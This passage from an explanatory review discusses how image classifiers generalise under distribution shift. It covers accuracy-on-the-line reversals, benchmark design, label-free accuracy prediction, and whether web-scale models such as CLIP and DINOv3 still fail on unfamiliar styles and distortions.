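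The team used established benchmarks, most of which change the source of the images while keeping the classes. For chest X-rays, models trained on four collections to detect whether an image shows any abnormality, with a fifth, MIMIC-CXR, as the OOD set. Terra Incognita tests models on wildlife photographs from a camera at a new location. VLCS has five classes from four photograph collections, with LabelMe held out for testing. PACS tests models on sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons.

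The table gives the largest subset with a Pearson correlation of −0.3 or lower, the team's threshold for an inverse relationship. The Spearman correlation uses only the models' ranks, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| OOD set | Images | Pearson, all images | Largest inverse subset | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
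| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Smaller subsets can show a much stronger reversal. On 10,000 of the chest X-rays, the correlation is −0.99. But for PACS and hospital 5, the rank correlation is positive, so a few unusual models may be producing the negative Pearson correlation. The evidence of a negative correlation is better for the other four.

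VLCS is the closest of these to testing a CIFAR-10 network on STL-10, since it keeps the classes and moves to another collection of ordinary photographs. Its overall correlation is 0.95, but the relationship is reversed on 30% of the images. The sketches in PACS look far less like their training images, but the search found hardly any reversal among them. Visual difference is therefore a poor guide to whether a cue has reversed. Selecting the images least similar to the training set also failed to find the reversed ones, and often gave a positive correlation.

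### Does the search create what it finds?

With thousands of images to choose from, a search could find some on which the weaker models did better by luck. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues selected images using 60% of the models, chose the settings with another 20%, and calculated the reported correlations on the final 20%. Luck specific to the first group should not carry over to the last. Random subsets of the same size almost always kept a positive correlation. On chest X-rays, the reversal was weaker but still present when the models used for selection and testing came from different design families. Subsets of different sizes, selected independently, also overlapped more than expected by chance.

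These controls make a pure accident unlikely, but they all reuse the images the search picked, even the final test, which used new models. Showing that the failure extends to new images would require a rule for recognising them, such as "taken in infrared", and a test of that rule on photographs not used in the search. The examples from Terra Incognita suggest such a rule. The search tended to select infrared pictures and partly hidden bobcats, and to leave out centred bobcats in daylight. The team also tried to generate descriptions with language and vision models, without consistent success.

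The size of a subset can also give an exaggerated impression of the failure. Imagine 1,000 images and a range of models from weak to strong:

- All models get 700 of the images right.
- On another 200, accuracy rises from 40% for the weakest model to 80% for the strongest.
- On the last 100, accuracy falls from 60% to 40%.

Overall accuracy rises from 84% for weaker models to 90% for stronger ones. Removing the 200 images on which stronger models do better leaves 800 images, 80% of the total, and makes the relationship inverse. Accuracy on this subset falls only from 95% to 92.5%, and 100 images account for the whole fall. A correlation measures how closely the models follow a line, whatever its slope. The 77% found for chest X-rays therefore doesn't mean that better models do worse on 77% of patients.

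Wrong labels could also produce a reversal, even without a spurious feature. If a healthy X-ray is labelled abnormal, better models will more often call it healthy and be marked wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues check for this by measuring the correlation on the images that most models get wrong, which should include many mislabelled ones. It was usually near zero, but it was −0.44 on the 7,500 hardest chest X-rays and −0.51 on the 500 hardest images from hospital 5, so label errors may explain part of the medical results.

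Vision-language models offer a further check on the labels of the selected images. Without training on these datasets, the models that did better on the source images also did better on the selected ones, with correlations of 0.62 on VLCS and 0.84 on Terra Incognita. If most of the selected images had wrong labels, the better vision-language models should have done worse on them as well. The team warns that this is not evidence that such models are robust, since the source and selected images may both be new to them, or both familiar.

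Salaudeen and colleagues write in their preprint that the positive correlation "is often" an artefact of pooling different images, but in the conference abstract they write that it "can be" one. Their results support the weaker wording. They show that an average can hide a reversed trend, but only partly show what causes the reversal. They had patient records for the chest X-rays, and one category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, was more common in the selected subset (68%) than in the full set (61%).

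### Which test sets could reveal the problem?

If the background still predicts the class in a test set, accuracy on that set cannot show how much a classifier depends on the background. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most popular benchmarks have this problem. They are meant to identify training methods that avoid spurious features, but a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well on them. The 2026 version of the paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold.

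In the ships-and-trucks example, the corresponding condition is q < 0.8, which makes the background less reliable than the object. A drop from 0.95 to 0.93 still favours the classifier that uses the background most.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this work, describes a collection of X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would do well at any hospital that treats patients before taking the X-ray, but it would miss the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Testing the model at more hospitals with the same practice wouldn't expose the problem.

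Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend choosing benchmarks that don't show accuracy on the line, and looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that change the cues. But a benchmark isn't good just because it shows no line, since a test set with random labels wouldn't show one either. A line also doesn't always rule out a reversed cue. In the example, a line appeared at q = 0.3 when all the classifiers depended on the background equally. It is safer to check directly how often the suspected cue agrees with the class.

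This check is easy on artificial datasets because their makers control the cue. In ColoredMNIST, the colour of a handwritten digit is correlated with its class, and the strength and direction of the correlation vary between parts of the dataset. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods are accurate on the +90% and +80% parts but not on the −90% part, where the correlation is reversed. Adding a +70% part still left the worst result far below the typical one, but adding a −80% part, which varied the direction of the correlation as well as its strength, brought the two much closer together.

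ObjectNet contains photographs of objects against unusual backgrounds. If those backgrounds were completely unrelated to the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet, a classifier that used only the background would be right about once in 113 images. With many classes, a cue can therefore do serious harm by becoming uninformative, even if it doesn't reverse. ObjectNet also changes viewpoint, so a loss of accuracy on it can't be attributed to backgrounds alone.

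### The case for the average

Defenders of accuracy on the line can reply that a correlation which holds in aggregate isn't spurious, a view that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues discuss and attribute to Wenzel's group. In the mixture above, the classifier with m = 0.8 scores 85.4% and the one with m = 0.2 scores 81.3%. Someone who will face exactly this mixture, and for whom every error is equally bad, should choose the first. It does fail on a subset of the mixture, but nobody will deploy it on that subset alone.

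They can also point to how the alternatives have performed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared training methods on seven datasets, each with images from several sources. Carefully implemented ordinary training, which minimises the average error, did as well as methods designed to generalise to new sources. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) write in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that work on such benchmarks has challenged the promise that modelling causes leads to robust generalisation.

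The reply is convincing for the mixture that was tested. It doesn't apply to users whose images will contain more reversed cases, or for whom those cases matter most, as with the untreated patients. In the example, the classifier with m = 0.8 loses its advantage once reversed images exceed about 21% of the total. The benchmark comparisons can't settle this either, because if greater use of the cue raises accuracy on the test set, a method that avoids the cue will look no better, and perhaps worse. Nagarajan and colleagues add that the results do not vindicate ordinary training, and may only mean that nobody has yet found a substantial improvement on it.

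Both sides accept that in-distribution (ID) accuracy is a good guide to out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy when the shift is mild. Teney and colleagues cite work by Mania and Sra that explains the familiar linear trend between the two by the mildness of the shift. The two sides disagree about whether the usual benchmarks represent the shifts that matter in practice.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

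A user with unlabelled images from the new source might hope to detect a failure before relying on the classifier. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for predicting accuracy on unlabelled images, using 1,444 models and 29 datasets. For each dataset, it calculated the Spearman correlation between the predicted scores and the true accuracies, and counted a method as effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

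Three of the better methods work in different ways. ATC sets a confidence threshold and predicts that accuracy will equal the share of new images above it. Agreement estimates accuracy from how often different models give the same answer. COTT compares the predicted labels with the mix of classes in the original validation images.

| Dataset | Main change | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Effective methods, of ten |
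|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | artificial damage | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| ObjectNet | viewpoint, background | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | new selection | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 4 |
| STL-10 | new source | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Terra Incognita | camera location | 0.37 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Waterbirds | cue reversed | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
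| CelebA | cue reversed | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
| CheXpert | patient group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

The methods work well on NICO++, where the backgrounds change, and badly on Waterbirds, where the usual pairing of bird and background is reversed. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and the test set consists of blond men, who are rare in training. Yu and colleagues suggest that models confidently label these men "not blond" because they have learned to associate blond hair with women. The same would happen with the ships and trucks. If a classifier is just as confident when the water is behind a truck as when it is behind a ship, ATC could predict 92% accuracy on the reversed dataset when the true accuracy is 40%.

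The failure is also partly due to the test sets in Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, which contain only the group on which models usually do worst. Every image in that group has the same true label, so a perfect classifier would predict only one class. COTT estimates low accuracy when predictions are this lopsided, which probably explains its strongly negative correlations.

As a control, Yu and colleagues applied five methods that don't need a mix of classes to one class of PACS at a time, and average correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.79. Averaging their main results for the same five methods gives about 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.28 on CelebA and −0.50 on CheXpert. Having a single class can't explain that difference, so spurious features remain the likelier cause, although PACS also differs from these datasets in other ways. Each of the three results comes from only 30 models, and the CelebA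 test set has 180 images.

Some methods need no images from the new source at all. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, compare a model's outputs on pairs of images from the original source. Let SV be the average squared distance between the output probabilities for two images of the same class, and AV the same average for two images of different classes. The score is

STAMP = 1 − SV / AV,

which is close to 1 when outputs vary much more between classes than within them. For medical images, they pair successive X-rays of one patient instead of images with the same label.

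Among 27 ImageNet models, a version of the measure with rescaled probabilities had a Spearman correlation of 0.984 with ObjectNet accuracy, and 0.949 after controlling for ImageNet accuracy. So even among models with similar ImageNet accuracy, outputs on ordinary ImageNet photographs helped predict which models would do better on ObjectNet. This is the best evidence here that source images can help predict accuracy under a change of viewpoint and background.

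STAMP did not have this advantage on chest X-rays. Across 44 models and four outside datasets, Mahbub and Biswas's STAMP had an average correlation of 0.715 with performance, compared with 0.727 for the models' performance on labelled source images. STAMP does not need those labels, but anyone who had them would have ranked the models slightly better by using source performance instead.

A reversed cue could make this score misleading too. Suppose one classifier uses only the background, another uses only the object, and both give their answers with complete certainty. On the training source, the background classifier is right 95% of the time and the object classifier 80%. Their STAMP scores are 0.90 (SV = 0.19, AV = 1.81) and 0.53 (SV = 0.64, AV = 1.36) respectively. The background classifier scores higher, but it is right on only 30% of the reversed images, compared with 80% for the object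 classifier. Fifty labelled images from the reversed dataset would almost certainly be enough to tell which is better there.

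## Do models pretrained on web-scale data still have this problem?

Most of the classifiers discussed so far learned from one curated dataset, such as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Many newer vision models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of web images, and they are far more accurate on sketches and paintings. Much of this improvement comes from training on sketches and paintings. When researchers removed such images from the training data, accuracy on them fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs stayed about the same.

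### What "out-of-distribution" means for a web-trained model

A network trained on ImageNet has seen almost no drawings, so ImageNet-Sketch is a real change for it. The same sketches may be quite familiar to CLIP, OpenAI's vision-language model, which learned from 400 million captioned images. They may also be familiar to the open versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images from the web. A test set that someone gathered separately still counts as OOD under the definition used so far, but the label no longer guarantees that its images are unfamiliar. The training data may include:

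- the test image itself, or a slightly cropped or shifted copy
- a different image that closely resembles it, such as another sketch of the same kind of dog
- images in the same style that show other things, such as sketches of chairs.

CLIP has one network for images and one for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar features. To classify an image x, a tester writes a caption such as "a photo of a dog" for each class k, computes its text features t_k, and picks the class with the largest cosine similarity cos(h(x), t_k). Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification because the tester doesn't fit the classifier to any labelled images. But captions can act as labels during training, since the model learns much the same thing from a web sketch captioned "my dog" as it would from a labelled sketch.

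### Removing close copies

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested how much CLIP's performance depends on training images that resemble the test images. They measured the similarity of two images as the cosine between their features in a separate CLIP model. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly labelled 35% of test sketches whose closest training image had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate in the training set.

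Near-duplicates alone can't explain much of the accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch. About 3.1% of its images had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had one in the ImageNet training set. If removing the near-duplicates from LAION-400M cut accuracy on those 3.1% of sketches from 69% to 35%, overall accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch would fall by about one percentage point.

The team therefore removed similar images as well as duplicates. For every test image t, they found its closest match in the ImageNet training set,

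s_I(t) = max over ImageNet images x of s(t, x),

and deleted every LAION image whose similarity to t exceeded s_I(t). Afterwards, LAION contained nothing closer to the test images than ImageNet did. They started from LAION-200M, a version of the collection without internal duplicates, added the ImageNet training photographs, and trained CLIP from scratch on each pruned set.

| Pruned for | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
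|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| six test sets together | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

The trend among networks trained only on ImageNet predicts about 14% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch at this level of ImageNet accuracy, so pruning removed about 5 of CLIP's 36 points of effective robustness. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close similarity between training and test images explains only a small part of CLIP's success, and attributed the rest to the scale and diversity of its training data.

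They also pointed out that CLIP could still learn what a sketch looks like from the images left after pruning. When the test image is a sketch of a dog, pruning removes sketches of dogs but leaves sketches of other animals and objects.

### Removing a whole style

To close that gap, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed drawings and paintings altogether. They classed images with fine texture as natural, those with flat or simplified texture as renditions, and mixtures as ambiguous. After labelling 19,000 random LAION images by hand, they trained classifiers to do this sorting and set the thresholds so that about 98% of the images put in each group belonged there. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

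The classifiers also showed that the earlier pruning had little effect on the share of renditions, which was at least 7.9% in LAION-200M and at least 6.4% in the pruned version. In the ImageNet training set, it was 0.4%. Some test sets were mixed too, including ImageNet-R, where at least 5% of the images were not renditions, so the team also cleaned those test sets.

They then trained the same CLIP design on several sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

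| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison, because the random sample also contains many ambiguous images. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a percentage point.

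CLIP still generalised to some extent without renditions, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance on test sets with up to 1,000 classes. Models that had seen more natural images also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that, without renditions, CLIP generalises to them about as poorly as networks trained on ImageNet. The true accuracy may be slightly lower than the table suggests, because with 98% precision, about a million of the "natural" images could be in the wrong group, and some of those are probably drawings.

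The 2024 paper says it directly challenges the 2023 one, but their measurements are compatible. CLIP gets a little of its accuracy from close copies of the test images and a lot from other images in the same style. It no longer follows that the accuracy remaining without the close copies came from features general enough to work on an unseen style.

The models in both papers were fairly small. As the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, the accuracy of a CLIP trained on natural images stayed at a steady fraction of that of one trained on a random sample, around 0.4 for most rendition test sets. The team expects this ratio to hold for larger datasets. That is reasonable, but newer models train on billions of images, far outside the tested range.

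### Distortions that are rare on the web

Few researchers can afford to clean a web-scale dataset and retrain a model. A cheaper approach is to make test images that the web is unlikely to contain. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, did this because the usual benchmark of damaged photographs, ImageNet-C, relies on noise, blur, weather effects and compression, all of which they found easily in LAION. Their replacement applies six artificial distortions, at five strengths each, to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "chair":

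- *Mosaic* rebuilds the photograph out of small pictures of similar colour.
- *Glitched* shifts horizontal strips and colour channels.
- *Vertical lines* redraws the image in bent line segments.
- *Geometric shapes* covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- *Stickers* pastes patches of other images over it.
- *Luminance checkerboard* brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

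To check that LAION-C's images are less familiar than ImageNet-C's, the team compared the mean and covariance of each dataset's CLIP features with those of LAION. The resulting distance, known as FID, was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. LAION-C was also harder for the models, but that could be because its distortions destroyed the objects. The team therefore fine-tuned one large vision transformer, pretrained on two billion LAION images, on distorted training photographs.

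| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The pretrained model made almost no mistakes on ordinary photographs of these classes, but it got three-quarters of the sticker images wrong. The gains from fine-tuning show that most of the distorted images still contained enough information to identify the class. But fine-tuning may teach cues that work only for these distortions, so the gains don't show that a model should have found that information without it.

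People found the images hard too. Li and colleagues showed them to 19 volunteers under laboratory conditions and compared the best person with the best of 58 models on each distortion. The best model was far ahead on stickers, shapes and checkerboards, and about level on the other three distortions, although people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. This comparison favours the models somewhat, because it picks the best model from a larger group. Even so, people had been far ahead in similar experiments a few years earlier.

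Models and people also tended to fail on different images. The team measured this with error consistency,

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.375. Between people and models, κ ranged from 0 to 0.4. High accuracy on LAION-C is therefore no sign that a model recognises objects as people do, and the team suspects that models use background pixels, among other cues.

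Two benchmarks from 2026 show that models still have trouble with more ordinary distortions. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested four families of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 49 kinds of alteration. Mild glass blur, which looks harmless to a person, lowered accuracy by about 8 points on one question set, and resampling and elastic warping lowered it by up to 34. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that everyday edits such as JPEG compression and brightness changes alter the features of six models from OpenAI and Meta enough to lower classification accuracy. Such edits are common on the web, so training on similar images evidently doesn't guarantee stable features.

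### Frozen features across drawing styles

CLIP's zero-shot accuracy depends on its text features as well as its image features. Linear probes test the image features alone. Odonnat and colleagues fitted almost 90,000 of them to 15 frozen vision transformers on 18 datasets. The models come from four families:

- *ViT* learned from the labels of 14 million ImageNet photographs.
- *DINOv2* and *DINOv3* learned without labels, from 142 million and 1.7 billion images.
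- *AIMv2* learned to generate image patches and captions from 12 billion image-text pairs.

Five of the datasets are drawing and design styles from DomainNet, a benchmark with the same 345 classes in every style. The table gives the accuracy of target-trained probes on the last layer's output of the 307-million-parameter model in each family.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | Clipart | Paintings | Sketches | Quick drawings | Infographics |
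|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 94.9% | 59.9% | 61.0% | 45.1% | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| DINOv2 | 99.0% | 82.3% | 77.9% | 73.9% | 59.6% | 44.3% |
| DINOv3 | 98.8% | 85.1% | 81.0% | 77.4% | 61.0% | 49.9% |
| AIMv2 | 98.1% | 86.3% | 82.1% | 79.4% | 60.7% | 56.4% |

Style alone can't account for the difference between DINOv3's 98.8% on CIFAR-10 and its 61.0% on DomainNet's quick drawings, because DomainNet is also a harder task. CIFAR-10 has ten broad classes and DomainNet has 345, so random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on DomainNet, and a drawing has many more wrong labels that nearly fit. Within DomainNet, where the number of classes is the same for every style, DINOv3 still scores 24 points lower on quick drawings than on clipart.

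The number of labelled images can't explain that drop either. The probes had 138,000 quick drawings to train on and only 39,066 clipart images, which should have favoured the quick drawings. Some of the drop may be unavoidable, because a few pen strokes may not contain enough information to tell similar classes apart. The 18 datasets did not include DomainNet's photographs, so these results don't measure how far accuracy falls between photographs and drawings.

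Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is a poor predictor of which model does best on sketches. DINOv2 is the most accurate on CIFAR-10, almost a point ahead of AIMv2, but AIMv2 is 5.5 points more accurate on sketches. ViT trails DINOv2 by only 4 points on CIFAR-10 but by 29 on sketches.

### Where the useful features are

A web-trained model may hold more information about an unfamiliar style than its last layer's output shows. Each layer of a transformer mixes information between patches, then passes each patch through a small network that usually expands the features to a larger number, applies a nonlinear function and compresses them again. Odonnat and colleagues probed eight places in every layer. The expanded features just after the nonlinear function were the best place to probe in 65% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. The number of features alone doesn't explain this, because the features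 just before the function are equally numerous but did worse than the ordinary output.

For the 307-million-parameter DINOv3, moving the probe to the best place in the network raised accuracy by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, 0.3 on clipart, 1.4 on sketches and 7.0 on quick drawings. Across the 18 datasets, the average gain correlated strongly with difficulty (ρ = 0.87). This is partly because a probe that is already 98.8% accurate can't gain 7 points, but accuracy on clipart could have risen by 15 points and barely changed. Accuracy on photographs of 100 aircraft variants rose by 4.1 points, so fine distinctions between classes can have a similar effect to an unfamiliar style.

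In the same paper, the team also fitted probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and applied them unchanged to test images with five kinds of damage, such as motion blur and snow, at three strengths. As the damage grew, the best layer was found earlier in the network, and its advantage over the final output increased. These results are averages over the 15 models, and the team again needed the test results to find the best layer.

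Even probes trained directly on damaged images did not recover all the lost accuracy. At the highest strength of damage, these probes on DINOv3 scored 95.6% with reduced contrast, 88.4% with speckle noise and 87.5% with motion blur, although they had only 8,000 training images instead of 50,000.

Uselis and Oh earlier found gains from intermediate layers in networks trained on a single dataset. When probes were trained on plenty of labelled target images, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the penultimate layer by 16.8 points on coloured digits whose link between colour and class had changed, and by 6.3 on CIFAR-10-C. Transformers gained only 1.1 and 1.3 points on the same two tests, and lost 0.2 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. When the probes were trained only on labelled source images, earlier layers still gained about 7 points on the digits and 20 on photographs of celebrities. Those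 gains can't come from learning new boundaries on target images, although target labels were still used to help choose the layer.

The results differ on ordinary photographs. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, probed every layer of four large models on STL-10, CIFAR-100 and Food-101. In ViT, DINOv2 and ConvNeXt, accuracy rose steadily with depth on all three datasets. These curves show no sign of a tunnel, even on Food-101, where accuracy declined with depth in the small CIFAR-10 networks.

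The fourth model, iGPT, lost accuracy from about halfway through the network. It is the largest of the four, with 1.4 billion parameters, but it learned to predict the next pixel of an image. Its last layers have to make that prediction, which depends more on the neighbouring pixels than on the kind of object. A large model's final features can therefore still be poor for classification if its training task doesn't require them to distinguish kinds of object.

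Mahaut and Baroni also checked whether an image's nearest neighbours in feature space shared its colour, texture or edge density. In ViT and ConvNeXt, both trained to classify, neighbours shared these properties much less often in the late layers than in the early ones. DINOv2 kept this information through almost all of its layers. This fits selective compression, since a classifier can discard whatever its labels don't require. But DINOv2 is also about three times the size of the other two models, so its training method may not be the only reason for the difference.

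### What scale has changed

DINOv3 comes in several sizes, and the smaller models were trained to copy the largest. Comparing them shows the effect of model size when the training images are roughly the same. For this comparison, Odonnat and colleagues again trained probes on the target data, using each model's final output.

| Dataset | 22 million parameters | 307 million | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
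| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 with speckle noise | 73.8% | 88.4% | 93.8% |
| Clipart | 73.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| Sketches | 62.5% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| Quick drawings | 62.7% | 61.0% | 68.2% |
| Infographics | 36.4% | 49.9% | 61.5% |
| RxRx1 (cells under a microscope) | 3.5% | 5.1% | 7.0% |

Larger models do much better on noisy images, sketches and infographics. Some of this improvement may come from the probe, which uses 384 features from the smallest model and 4,096 from the largest. Performance on quick drawings improves far less with size, and the 307-million-parameter model does slightly worse on them than a model one-fourteenth its size.

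Accuracy stayed very low on RxRx1, which involves a change of instrument. An accuracy of 7% is far above chance with 1,139 classes, but the task may be hard for any model. A probe at the best place in the largest model scored 12.1%, so the model has learned some things that its final output doesn't reflect.

More training images alone don't always help much. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* gives failure scores on ImageNet-C, where a lower score is better.

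In that 2025 comparison, a small CLIP model scored 38.4 when trained on LAION-400M and 37.5 when trained on a LAION set five times as large. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 39.3. Using a bigger network made more difference than using the larger dataset. Among models trained on OpenAI's 400 million images, the small design scored 35.6 and a large one scored 24.8.

Among the four model families that Odonnat and colleagues probed, those with more pretraining had better final features. Moving the probe to the best place removed 15.7% of the errors for ViT, which had the least pretraining, and 7.6% for DINOv3, which had the most. Model size had no clear effect on this gain. The team suggests that models with more pretraining are more likely to have seen images like the test images, and notes that pretraining collections typically include the flower and pet datasets. But the families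 also differ in design and training method, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

It is therefore still unclear how much of the progress on drawings since CLIP comes from more general features and how much from more drawings in the training data. To find out, someone could train two models of DINOv3's size on the same number of images, one with drawings and one without, and fit the same DomainNet probes to both.
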